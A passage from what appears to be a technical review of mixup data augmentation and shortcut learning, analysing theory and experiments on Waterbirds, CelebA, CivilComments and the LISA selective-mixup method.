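The failure can occur only when examples of different classes lie approximately on a line. The same paper proves that if no blend coincides with a training example of another class, the best mixup classifier labels every training example correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sampled blends were well away from training images of any third class, and a ResNet-18 trained with mixup reached nearly the same training error as one trained without it, even at α = 1,024. These results cast doubt on Guo and colleagues' explanation for the harm on CIFAR-100, but not on the harm itself, because a network can fit its training images and still do worse on new ones.

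Baena and colleagues tested a milder remedy, which reduces the weight of blends between distant images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, mixup raised the error from 6.20% to 6.36%, and the local version lowered it to 5.97%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that mixup does harm. On CIFAR-10, mixup (4.13%) and the local version (4.03%) both had clearly lower error than ordinary training (4.98%). Discarding the distant pairs gave no improvement over mixup on these image sets, which suggests that blends between distant images are useful even if some are misleading.

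Plotted by class and attribute, waterbirds on land sit at a corner of a square, so no average of other groups can coincide with them. Blends may still coincide with this group inside the network. If a layer retains only the background, it represents waterbirds on land the same way as landbirds on land and many blends labelled "landbird".

Smoothing also affects *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequency of correct answers. A prediction of 75% halfway up the ramp is too low if every real example found there is a waterbird. On ImageNet, Carratino and colleagues measured an average calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points at α = 0.25 and 7.1 at α = 0.5. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.7%. They point out that a mixup network is trained on shrunken inputs and labels but tested on unshrunken images. Shrinking the test images as well, and reversing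 the shrinkage in the output, reduced the gap at α = 0.5 to 2.8 points. On artificially corrupted images, however, this correction increased the gap from 7.9 to 11.0 points, so the lower confidence produced by mixup can help when test images differ from the training images.

Such averages can hide harm to a small group. Lee and colleagues attribute mixup's better performance to its emphasis on representative examples, but this emphasis may worsen performance on the waterbirds on land.

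### Two features that always agree

We can separate smoothing from the choice of feature using an example where a core feature x and a shortcut s agree in every training example. All waterbirds are at (x, s) = (1, 1), all landbirds are at (−1, −1), and the classes are equally large. As in Waterbirds-100%, every blend has x = s, and we call this common value t.

A linear model with log-odds w_x x + w_s s gives a blend the log-odds (w_x + w_s)t. The mixup loss therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights. This is the one-feature problem again, with w_x + w_s in place of w, so at α = 1 the minimum is at a sum of about 3.5. Three ways to reach it are:

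| Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Mixup loss | "Waterbird" for a waterbird on water, (1, 1) | "Waterbird" for a waterbird on land, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 97% | 97% |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 97% | 50% |
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 97% | 3% |

All three classifiers are equally smooth along the line between the clusters and have exactly the same mixup loss, even though one classifies waterbirds on land correctly and another misclassifies all of them.

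The penalties lead to the same conclusion. For a linear model on data centred at zero, Zhang, Deng and colleagues show that they reduce to a multiple of wᵀΣ̂w, where w is the list of weights and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Every entry of Σ̂ is 1 here, so wᵀΣ̂w = (w_x + w_s)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. An ordinary penalty on large weights, w_x² + w_s², would favour an even split. Oh and Yun use the same geometry, with μ = (1, 1), to show that the mixup loss barely changes when the weights move along (1, −1), and does not change at all in the limit where the clouds shrink to points.

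A deep network also has this problem. For any classifier f(x, s), linear or not, the mixup loss on these data depends only on the values f(t, t), so it does not constrain the prediction at (1, −1).

The classifier that training reaches then depends on the scale of the features and the starting weights. Gradient descent from zero gives both features the same weight, because they have the same value in every blend. If the shortcut is a stronger signal, with values of ±2 instead of ±1, its weight grows twice as fast, and mixup training ends with weights of about 0.7 for the core feature and 1.4 for the shortcut. The classifier then gives a waterbird on land, now at (1, −2), an 11% probability of being a waterbird. Under ordinary training, both weights keep growing in the same ratio, and that probability falls towards zero. Mixup makes the wrong prediction less confident, but accuracy on waterbirds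 on land is 0% with either method.

CutMix can produce points off the diagonal. Oh and Yun note that taking the first feature from a waterbird and the second from a landbird gives the point (1, −1). Its label is half waterbird and half landbird, so the loss there is lowest when the two weights are equal. This breaks the tie by giving bird and background equal weight, and the classifier then assigns a real waterbird on land a 50% probability of being a waterbird.

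Real conflicting examples favour the core feature, because the loss on a waterbird at (1, −1) depends on w_x − w_s, but they provide the same evidence in training without mixup. Noise can also break the tie between the features, in favour of the one that varies less within each class, which may well be the background.

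## Whether random mixup weakens or strengthens a shortcut

When a core feature and a shortcut agree exactly in every training example, the mixup loss does not favor either. In photographs, though, one usually varies more than the other. Birds' bills, for example, differ in shape, angle and sharpness between pictures, while a lake is usually a large patch of blue. Two theoretical results on such features seem to contradict each other. In one, mixup makes a linear classifier rely almost entirely on the shortcut. In the other, mixup lets a network learn features that ordinary training misses.

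### The feature that varies least

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, study logistic regression with two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1. They divide the input into a low-variance part L and a high-variance part H. In a photograph, L might be a background that looks the same throughout a class, and H the object itself.

Variance here means variation within a class. To measure it for both classes at once, multiply each input x by its label y. A feature that always equals the label then becomes a constant 1, with no variance. Let Σ_L be the covariance matrix of yx over the coordinates in L, and let w_H be the part of the weight vector that acts on H. The theorem makes two assumptions. The average of yx over L is not zero, so L carries some information about the class, and the variance of yx in every direction within H exceeds some positive number ρ. Every weight vector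 w* that minimises the mixup loss then satisfies

‖w*_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". As the variation of the background within each class shrinks to zero, so does the weight on the object, however well the object separates the classes. The theorem covers every symmetric distribution of the mixing weight λ except the one that never mixes, so no choice of α avoids the effect.

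Chidambaram and Ge prove the same bound for label smoothing alone, so softened labels are enough to produce the effect without blending images.

A made-up dataset with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds shows the mechanism. The shortcut s is 0.5 for every waterbird and −0.5 for every landbird. The core feature x is 1 or 3 for a waterbird and −1 or −3 for a landbird, with equal chances. The gap between the classes is wider in x than in s, but x varies within each class. The classifier computes the log-odds of "waterbird" as w_x x + w_s s.

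All blends with the same two classes and the same λ share one label and one value of the shortcut. Their core features vary, with an average of four times the shortcut value. Replacing the weights (w_x, w_s) with (0, w_s + 4w_x) therefore keeps the average log-odds the same and removes all the variation around it. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the log-odds, so the loss at the average log-odds is lower than the average of the losses. The replacement lowers the mixup loss whenever w_x is not 0, so the minimum has w_x = 0. At α = 1, the best w_s is about 7, and the classifier gives a waterbird on land a 3% probability of being a waterbird.

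The same replacement also lowers the ordinary loss, but that loss has no minimum in this example. It keeps falling as the weights grow, so the outcome depends on the direction in which they grow. Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin direction, which is the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example log-odds of at least 1 in favour of its class. Here those weights are (0.8, 0.4). For a waterbird on land, the log-odds are 0.6 if x = 1 and 2.2 if x = 3, so this classifier classifies both correctly.

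*Weight decay*, the usual penalty on large weights, also favours the core feature in this example, because it takes four units of shortcut weight to replace one unit of core weight. Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version. Suppose that for every direction in L there is a direction in H along which every example lies further on its own class's side. Then, under ordinary training with weight decay, the part of the weight vector in H accounts for at least half of the vector's squared length. The same is true of the largest-margin classifier, for which H's share in the example is 80%.

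The methods differ in how they treat an example that is already classified correctly. For an unmixed waterbird, log-odds of 5 and of 15 both give an ordinary loss close to zero, so a core feature whose strength varies adds little loss. With mixup, the loss on each blend is lowest at a specific log-odds value and rises above that value as well as below it. Least squares has this property even without mixup. In the example, least squares would also put all its weight on the shortcut, because the shortcut fits the labels exactly.

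### A marked pixel and coloured digits

To test the theorem, Chidambaram and Ge took two classes from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars, 10,000 training images) and two from CIFAR-100 (apples and aquarium fish, 1,000 training images). In every training image, they replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged. The red value identifies the class perfectly in training, but it is so small that a classifier needs a large weight to use it.

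They trained logistic regression with 20 values of mixup's α between 0 and 8 and, separately, with 20 strengths of weight decay between 0 and 0.1. They ran each setting five times. Test error was high at every value of α and much lower at every weight decay strength above zero. Comparing the learned weights confirmed that the mixup classifiers relied on the marked pixel.

One of the 20 values was α = 0, which is ordinary training without a penalty, and the error was high there too. The experiment therefore shows that mixup failed to remove a shortcut that weight decay removed, but not that mixup increased the model's reliance on the pixel.

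A second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Chidambaram and Ge gave each of the ten digits its own very dark background colour in training and reassigned the colours among the digits for testing. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Again, mixup failed at every setting, and weight decay succeeded at every strength above zero.

Weight decay's success in these two tests depended on the shortcuts being faint. It favours whichever feature has the stronger signal, and the experimenters made sure that this was the core feature. Chidambaram and Ge point out that the colours had to be dark for weight decay to work, whereas mixup would fail with brighter colours as well. In Waterbirds the background fills most of the picture, so it is not faint, and Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy.

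Both tests used small models, and Chidambaram and Ge name the small scale as a limitation. For work on rare groups, a more important limitation is that the training sets contained no conflicting examples. Every aeroplane had the aeroplane pixel, and every 7 had the colour of the 7s. The shortcut therefore did not vary within a class, which is the case where the theorem forces the weight on the core feature to zero.

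Conflicting examples give the shortcut some variance, so the bound no longer forces the core weight to zero. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, the product of the class and background codes (each 1 or −1) has a variance of 0.19.

In the example with x and s, if 5% of the images in each class have the shortcut value of the other class, least squares, which random mixup leaves unchanged, gives the core feature a weight of 0.22 and the shortcut a weight of 1.02. The classifier then gets a waterbird on land right if x = 3 and wrong if x = 1. Without the conflicting examples, it got every waterbird on land wrong. A small share of conflicting examples can therefore move weight back to the core feature, although the figures would differ for cross-entropy, since these are for squared error.

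### What the result says about networks

In a linear model, a feature that varies in the input also varies in the output, but a deep network can map many different bills to nearly the same internal representation. The variance of the pixels therefore no longer determines which feature gives the steadiest prediction.

For models of any kind, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker statement. Let g be the vector of predicted class probabilities. Then

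mixup loss of g ≥ lowest possible mixup loss + C · V

where C is a positive constant and V is the variance of g among blends with the same two classes and the same λ, averaged over classes and λ. A network cannot come close to the lowest loss unless its predictions for such blends are nearly identical.

The inequality doesn't determine which feature the network uses to achieve this. A network that recognised every bird perfectly could give steady predictions without the background, but one that recognises birds only some of the time would get steadier predictions by also using the lake. The result for networks is therefore compatible with mixup helping or harming, depending on how hard the core feature is to recognise. The MNIST test is evidence of harm in one small network, on data where colour always predicted the class.

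### Features that ordinary training misses

Two 2023 papers reach a more favourable conclusion about mixup: *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, by Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, and a paper by Zou and colleagues. Both analyse how a two-layer network changes during training on data that a linear classifier cannot separate. According to Chidambaram and Ge's summary, both prove that training with mixup can teach a network several features of a class where ordinary training fails to. In Zou and colleagues' data, one of these features is common and the other is rare.

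Such results assume *multi-view* data, in which each class has more than one feature that is sufficient to identify it. For example, an aeroplane can be identified by its nose or its tail, and most pictures show both. A network that has learned only tails classifies most aeroplanes correctly but fails when the tail is out of view.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a three-layer convolutional network on data of this kind and finds a smaller benefit. In the data, each class has two features. Most images contain both, and a few contain only one at full strength. With ordinary training, the network learns only one feature per class, depending on its random starting weights, so it misclassifies about half of the test images that contain only one feature.

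Li and colleagues prove that mixup leaves this accuracy unchanged. What it does change is how strongly the network responds to the features of each class. The total response grows by a factor of at least

0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

where C₂ is the amount by which blending weakens an image's own features, and C₃ is the amount by which it strengthens the features of other classes. If features have size 1 and the other image has a 20% share, C₂ and C₃ are both 0.2, and the factor is 3. The stronger response makes the network more accurate on test images with extra noise.

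If the feature that the network happened to learn is the background, a stronger response to it does not help the network classify a waterbird on land. Li and colleagues did not test this case, and in their model both features of a class are valid.

Their finding that mixup does not add a second feature seems to contradict the Midpoint Mixup paper, but the two analyses cover different blends. Li and colleagues require C₂ + C₃ to be below 0.6, so that the original image dominates. In an even blend with features of size 1, C₂ and C₃ are both 0.5, which breaks the condition. The 2023 papers use a single fixed mixing weight, and Midpoint Mixup uses even blends. Ordinary mixup falls between the two. If each blend keeps the whole label of one image, as in the equivalent form of the mixup loss, then at α = 1 the other image has a share below 30% in about half of the blends. Only those blends meet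 the condition of Li and colleagues, so neither analysis fully describes ordinary mixup.

In the model of Li and colleagues, the network learns the second feature if the augmentation sometimes removes the first. Random cropping and CutOut, which blanks out a square of the image, can both do this. If a crop cuts off an aeroplane's tail, the network has to use the nose. According to their analysis, CutMix both removes and mixes features.

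The accuracies in their experiments follow this order:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Mixup | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| Random cropping | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| CutMix | 71.5% | 79.2% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the four kinds of training ranked in the same order for both networks. The rankings use average accuracy on ordinary test images, with no planted shortcut and no results by group. Mixup's gain of two to four points on CIFAR-100 could come from stronger features or from smoothing.

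### When a second feature makes predictions steadier

Chidambaram and Ge argue that their theorem is compatible with the 2023 results. In the Midpoint Mixup paper, a model trained with mixup learns several features when doing so makes its predictions vary less. In Zou and colleagues' data, the common and rare features are both constant within a class, while the noise varies a great deal. Reducing the variation in predictions then favours learning both features over fitting the noise.

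Suppose 5% of waterbird photographs don't show the bill, another 5% don't show the feet, and the rest show both. A score that is 1 when the bill is visible and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.0475. Averaging it with the same kind of score for the feet gives 1 in 90% of the photographs and 0.5 in the other 10%, for a variance of 0.0225. Using both features more than halves the variance, so mixup encourages the model to learn both.

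If the feet are replaced with a lake that appears in every waterbird photograph, a score based on the lake alone has no variance. Averaging it with the bill score raises the variance to about 0.012, so the preference for low variance that favoured using the bill and feet together now favours using the lake alone.

By this account, mixup helps when several imperfect features can compensate for one another, and it harms when a shortcut is more consistent than any of them. The harm should be greatest if the attribute is nearly constant within each class, and smaller if the training set has many conflicting examples or the attribute looks different from image to image.

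The papers also use different baselines for mixup. The 2023 results are relative to ordinary training without a weight penalty, while Chidambaram and Ge compare mixup with ordinary training plus weight decay. Mixup could do better than the first baseline and worse than the second on the same data.

None of the favourable results covers a waterbird on land. In the model of Li and colleagues, a typical image can contain features of other classes, but their size is at most 0.4, while the image's own features have a size of at least 1. Learning a second feature helps in this model because the first is sometimes missing. In a photograph of a waterbird on land, a full-strength forest, the typical background of the other class, replaces the usual water. A network that has learned both the bird and the background receives contradictory signals, so learning the bird as an additional feature is not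 enough unless the bird outweighs the forest.

### Random mixup on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

*UMIX* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that gives some blends more weight than others. For comparison, it includes results for ordinary training and random mixup, taken from the experiments of Yao and colleagues. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs.

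| Data set | Average, ordinary | Average, mixup | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 ± 0.2% | 81.0 ± 0.2% | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 56.2 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 95.8 ± 0.0% | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 46.4 ± 0.5% |
| CivilComments | 92.2 ± 0.1% | 90.8 ± 0.8% | 56.0 ± 3.6% | 67.2 ± 1.2% |

Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and rose by 11.2 points on CivilComments. The difference of 1.4 points on CelebA is well within the variation between runs.

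It is doubtful that the fall on Waterbirds supports Chidambaram and Ge's theorem, because average accuracy fell too. If the average weights each group by its share of the training set, as in the results of Sagawa and colleagues, the two common groups make up 95% of it, and a classifier that merely relied more on the background would still average about 95%. An average of 81.0% would mean that the mixup network misclassified between 18% and 20% of the birds in the common groups, where the background indicates the right class. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also narrowed, from 33.3 to 24.8 points. Mixup seems to have made this network worse in general, perhaps because of an unsuitable α or stopping point, and the figures don't show that it strengthened the shortcut.

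On CivilComments, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 11.2. Mixup may have made the classifier rely less on mentions of a religion or another identity. But if the worst group consists of toxic comments, a classifier that simply labels more comments toxic would also do better on that group. Accuracies for all 16 groups would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a general shift towards "toxic" would raise accuracy on every toxic group and lower it on every non-toxic one.

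Han and colleagues suggest that mixup fails to help the worst group because it does not increase the influence of rare groups on the loss. Mixing random pairs indeed does not increase that influence, which fits the results for Waterbirds and CelebA but cannot explain the gain on CivilComments.

The variance account fits all three results a little better. In Waterbirds, the background is nearly constant within each class, and mixup lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, only blond hair is closely tied to gender. The dark-haired training photographs show 71,629 women and 66,874 men, so gender varies almost as much as it can within that class. Mixup made no measurable difference on CelebA. In CivilComments, some toxic and some non-toxic comments mention a given identity while others in each class do not, and mixup helped.

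But three data sets are too few to test the account, and they differ in other ways. The experimenters used a ResNet-50 for the photographs in Waterbirds and CelebA, and DistilBERT, a language model, for the comments in CivilComments. If they applied mixup the same way as Yao and colleagues' own method, the kind of mixing also differed between data sets.

The same comparison includes Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Average accuracy was 70.3% with ordinary training and 71.2% with mixup. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 5.3 points, so the 0.9-point gap is not evidence of a difference.

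Results for ordinary training also vary between papers. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7% in this table and 60.0% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. On CelebA, it is 47.8% and 41.1%, respectively. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore hard to interpret unless the same researchers trained both under the same conditions.

*Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reprints the earlier figures for ordinary training and mixup, so it is not a replication. It adds results for giving rare groups more weight without mixing, which produced worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 69.2% on CivilComments. Random mixup came within two points of reweighting on CivilComments but was more than 30 points behind it on the other two data sets.

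Recent comparisons of methods against shortcuts have concentrated on methods other than mixup. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, chose five correction methods, including group DRO but not mixup. They worked with small data sets in which the shortcut was as common in the validation set as in the training set, and found that having so few validation images from rare groups made the choice of settings unreliable. Anyone who uses mixup on such data has to choose α with the same shortage of images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list mixup among the general augmentation methods that others have tried against shortcuts, but their own benchmark compares oversampling of rare groups with methods that separate the class from the attribute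 inside the network.

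## Mixing pairs chosen by class and attribute

Mixing random pairs leaves the association between class and background as strong as before. If the training set records each image's attribute, a rule can select better pairs. Yao and colleagues use two such rules in their method, LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation).

### The two pairing rules

At each training step, LISA draws a batch of images and a mixing weight λ, then applies one of two rules to the batch:

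- With probability p_sel, it pairs each image with a random image of the same class and a different attribute, such as a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land.
- Otherwise, it pairs each image with a random image of the same attribute and a different class, such as a waterbird on land with a landbird on land.

It then blends images and labels with the usual mixup formulas. A same-class blend of waterbirds keeps the label "waterbird" no matter how much forest is in the background. In a same-attribute blend, the background stays forest or water while the label changes with the mix of birds. If the four combinations of class and attribute are drawn as the corners of a square, these blends lie along the sides instead of the diagonal.

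Yao and colleagues chose p_sel by validation. They used 0.5 on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, and 1 on CivilComments, which left only same-class pairs. In their experience, same-class pairs help more when the attribute has many values or the shortcut is weak, and same-attribute pairs help more when the shortcut is strong.

### Why the correlation disappears

Code the class y and the attribute a as +1 or −1 again. In a same-class pair, the second image has attribute −a₁, so the blend has the coordinates

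ỹ = y

ã = λa₁ − (1 − λ)a₁ = (2λ − 1)a₁

LISA draws λ from the symmetric distribution Beta(2, 2), so 2λ − 1 averages zero. Because λ is also independent of the images, ã and the product ỹã both average zero, and the covariance is zero whatever the four counts in the table are. For a same-attribute pair, ỹ = (2λ − 1)y₁ and ã = a, so the covariance is again zero.

Without symmetry, ã can remain correlated with the class. For example, if λ were always 0.7 and the first image of each same-class pair were drawn at random from the Waterbirds training set, ã would equal 0.4a₁, and its correlation with the class would still be 0.87.

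Pooling the two kinds of blend can bring back a little correlation between class and attribute, because the average class and average attribute differ between the two kinds. With p_sel = 0.5 and first images drawn at random from Waterbirds, the correlation over all blends is −0.12. It is zero if either the classes or the attributes are balanced. The pseudocode for LISA uses an ordinary batch, but the paper's appendix describes drawing a batch from each group, which balances both.

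The made-up classifier with a bird score and a background score shows the effect on a shortcut. Least squares on the original images gave the bird score a weight of 0.15 and the background score a weight of 0.71. On same-class blends, the background score has no correlation with the class or with the bird score, so its weight is zero. The prediction becomes

0.54 × bird score − 0.24

A typical waterbird on land now gets 0.30 instead of −0.67, and a typical landbird on water gets −0.79 instead of 0.45, so both now have the correct sign. With same-attribute blends, the classifier also gives the background score no weight.

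### Every pair needs a conflicting example

The product of the class code y and the attribute code a is +1 for the two common groups in Waterbirds and −1 for the two rare ones. Under either rule, the paired images share one code and differ in the other, so their products have opposite signs. Every pair therefore contains one image from a common group and one from a rare group.

The 240 conflicting images make up 5% of the training set but fill half the places in LISA's pairs. One pass of 4,795 same-class blends would use each waterbird on land about 20 times, compared with once in ordinary training. LISA thus changes how often each group appears in training as well as the images themselves. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) links much of the benefit to this side effect.

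If there are no conflicting examples, as in Waterbirds-100%, neither rule can form any pairs. If only one of the rare groups has examples, some pairs are possible but not all. Without waterbirds on land, for example, LISA could still mix landbirds on land with landbirds on water, but every waterbird image it used would have a water background.

CelebA has the same structure with different counts. The groups with product −1 are the 1,387 blond men and the 71,629 dark-haired women, who are the largest group in the data set. Pairs of dark-haired people are therefore plentiful, but every blond same-class pair and every same-attribute pair of men includes a blond man.

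### A theorem on worst-group error

Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training and random mixup in a simplified setting. Its assumptions are:

- The examples in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix Σ in all four groups.
- The difference between the class averages, Δ, is the same for both attributes.
- The two classes are equally common, and so are the two attributes. Each rare group has a share ρ of the data, with ρ below one quarter.
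- Every method fits a linear classifier by least squares.

Let Δ̃ be the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird in the whole training set. Because most waterbirds are on water, Δ̃ includes part of the difference between water and land:

Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4ρ)δ

where δ is the change in the features from land to water. For ordinary training and random mixup, the covariance of features and class is proportional to Δ̃. Under either of LISA's rules it is proportional to Δ, so the background's contribution drops out. This is the zero-correlation result for many features at once.

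The theorem has two further conditions. They measure lengths in standard deviations within a group, ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), and use the correlation ξ between Δ and Δ̃ in that measure. For some large enough constant C, they require

ξ < min(‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖) − Cρ

4E[λ²] ≥ ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖·‖Δ‖

Then LISA has a lower worst-group error than the other two methods for every value of p_sel, up to a sampling error of order (p log n)/n + p/(ρn), where n is the number of examples and p is the number of features.

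These conditions exclude most cases of practical interest. For Beta(2, 2), 4E[λ²] is 1.2, so if Δ and Δ̃ have equal length, that length can be at most 0.77 standard deviations. At this distance, even the best classifier labels only about 65% of the examples correctly. The condition on ξ requires Δ and δ to point in partly opposite directions, so putting a bird on water must make it slightly more like a landbird in some feature. If bird and background occupy separate, independent features, the condition narrowly fails.

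The conclusion still holds in that last case. With unlimited data, LISA gives the background no weight and achieves the lowest worst-group error possible for a linear classifier. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so LISA does not necessarily fail when they are not met. The sampling error is a more practical concern, because ρn is the number of examples in a rare group. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a linear classifier fitted to those features.

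### Worst-group accuracy against simpler methods

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with ordinary training, upweighting (which gives rare groups more weight in training) and group DRO (which minimises the loss of the worst group). Worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 56.0 ± 3.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
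| Upweighting | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | 69.2 ± 0.9% | 66.0 ± 0.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 1.1% | 87.2 ± 1.6% | 70.0 ± 2.0% | 68.6 ± 0.8% |
| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6% | 89.3 ± 1.1% | 72.6 ± 0.1% | 73.3 ± 0.2% |

On Waterbirds, LISA gains 25.5 points over ordinary training but only 1.2 over upweighting, and it is 1.4 points behind group DRO. With three runs each, the two smaller differences do not establish a ranking. Upweighting had a higher average accuracy than LISA, 95.1% against 91.8%. LISA's lead over upweighting is larger on the other data sets, at 3.4 points on CivilComments, 6.0 on CelebA and 7.3 on Colored MNIST. On CivilComments, however, Fish, a method that aligns the training gradients of different attributes, reached 71.1%.

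In Colored MNIST, the class is whether a handwritten digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and the attribute is its colour, red or green. Colour agrees with the class for 80% of the training images. The experimenters also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, and colour is the better predictor. Ordinary training averages 27.8% accuracy on the test set, which suggests that colour points to the wrong class there. A classifier that read every digit perfectly and ignored colour would score about 75%. LISA's average of 74.0% and upweighting's 72.2% are both close to that ceiling.

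The paper describes its CelebA set-up inconsistently. Its summary table lists hair colour as the attribute and "man v.s. women" as the classes. Its appendix lists hair colour as the class and gender as the attribute, and describes the data preparation as following Sagawa and colleagues. The appendix is probably right, since the paper's worst-group accuracy for ordinary training is not far from what Sagawa and colleagues found with hair colour as the class. At p_sel = 0.5, LISA would blend the same kinds of pairs either way, but the labels would differ, and so would the classifier.

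### Whether the gains come from cancelling the shortcut

Yao and colleagues claim that LISA works because it cancels the association between class and attribute, and not because blending supplies extra data. Their case has five premises:

1. Random mixup also supplies extra data, but LISA has higher worst-group accuracy.
2. Mixing images within a single group supplies extra data too, and LISA also does better than that.
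3. LISA keeps a lead when the other kinds of mixing are combined with upweighting.
4. On data without an association between class and attribute, LISA has no advantage.
5. LISA's predictions depend less on the attribute than those of other methods.

The worst-group accuracies behind the first three premises are:

| Pairs | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
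| Random | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% | 3.1% |
| Within a group | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% | 24.0% |
| Random, with upweighting | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% | 71.8% |
| Within a group, with upweighting | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% | 73.3% |

Premises 1 and 2 are true, but the methods they compare also differ in how much weight they give the rare groups. The comparison in premise 3 is closer to a fair test. There, LISA beats the better upweighted alternative by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 3.3 on CivilComments and 1.5 on Colored MNIST.

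The same figures are evidence against the claim on two data sets, where most of LISA's advantage over plain upweighting does not depend on its choice of pairs. Random mixup with upweighting achieves 4.7 points of LISA's 6.0-point advantage on CelebA and 5.8 points of its 7.3-point advantage on Colored MNIST. But on Waterbirds and CivilComments, adding random mixup to upweighting lowered worst-group accuracy, and LISA's choice of pairs may matter more there.

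In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, both of LISA's rules contributed to the result, and same-attribute pairs did slightly better than same-class pairs. This fits the view that same-attribute pairs work well when shortcuts are strong, although class and attribute are less strongly associated in CelebA than in the other two datasets.

For premise 4, Yao and colleagues gave all groups the same number of examples. On the balanced Waterbirds data, ordinary training reached 88.07%, random mixup 88.23% and LISA 87.05%. Random mixup was also ahead on CelebA and Colored MNIST. They do not specify whether these are average or worst-group accuracies, and they give no standard deviations. The result suggests that LISA is not a better general-purpose augmentation than random mixup. But a method that helped only by rebalancing the groups would also lose its advantage on balanced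 data, so premise 4 cannot establish whether LISA cancels the shortcut through blending or through resampling.

Some of the paper's other results fit premise 4 poorly. Yao and colleagues also tested LISA on five data sets in which the test attributes never occur in training, and LISA had the best result on all five. In one of these, RxRx1, the classifier identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a set of cells received, and the attribute is the experimental batch. Class and batch have a Cramér's V of 0.0067, so there is almost no association to cancel. LISA reached 31.9% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training and 26.5% for random mixup. It paired images of the same class, whatever their batch. Blending across batches may teach a network to ignore differences between batches, which is a different mechanism from removing a correlation between batch and class.

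In MetaShift, another of the five datasets, the task is to tell cats from dogs in unfamiliar surroundings. Yao and colleagues created four levels of difficulty by choosing training backgrounds for the dogs that were less and less like the test background. From the easiest level to the hardest, LISA beat the best of four other methods by 1.2, 0.8, 1.9 and 3.3 points. They report these leads as relative improvements of up to 9.6%, which makes them look larger.

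For premise 5, Yao and colleagues measured *invariance*, the degree to which predictions for a class stay the same when the attribute changes. In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict the attribute from the classifier's raw outputs. On Waterbirds, it predicted the background with 95.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 90.3% after LISA. These accuracies are hard to interpret because, if class and background are associated in the data, the outputs of a perfect bird classifier also predict the background.

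A better test compares the outputs for the same class on different backgrounds. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical:

| Training | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.888 | 6.286 |
| Random mixup | 2.912 | 4.737 |
| LISA | 0.134 | 0.567 |

By this measure, LISA's outputs depend far less on the attribute. Random mixup made outputs depend more on the background in Waterbirds but less on colour in Colored MNIST, which adds to the mixed evidence on whether it strengthens shortcuts. LISA's internal representations also depend less on the attribute, but the change is smaller, with the corresponding divergence on Waterbirds falling from 3.592 to 1.912. The network evidently still represents the background to some extent, although its final output depends little on it.

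LISA had a lower divergence than the three methods in the comparison that penalise differences between attributes during training. The comparison does not include upweighting or group DRO, which come closest to LISA in accuracy. Premise 5 therefore establishes that LISA weakens the shortcut, but not that it does so better than giving rare groups more weight.

### Penalising the path between two attributes

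Research on fairness uses similar pairs for a different purpose. *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) starts from classifiers that treat two populations differently, such as women and men. These populations differ in the value of one attribute, whereas groups are defined by both class and attribute.

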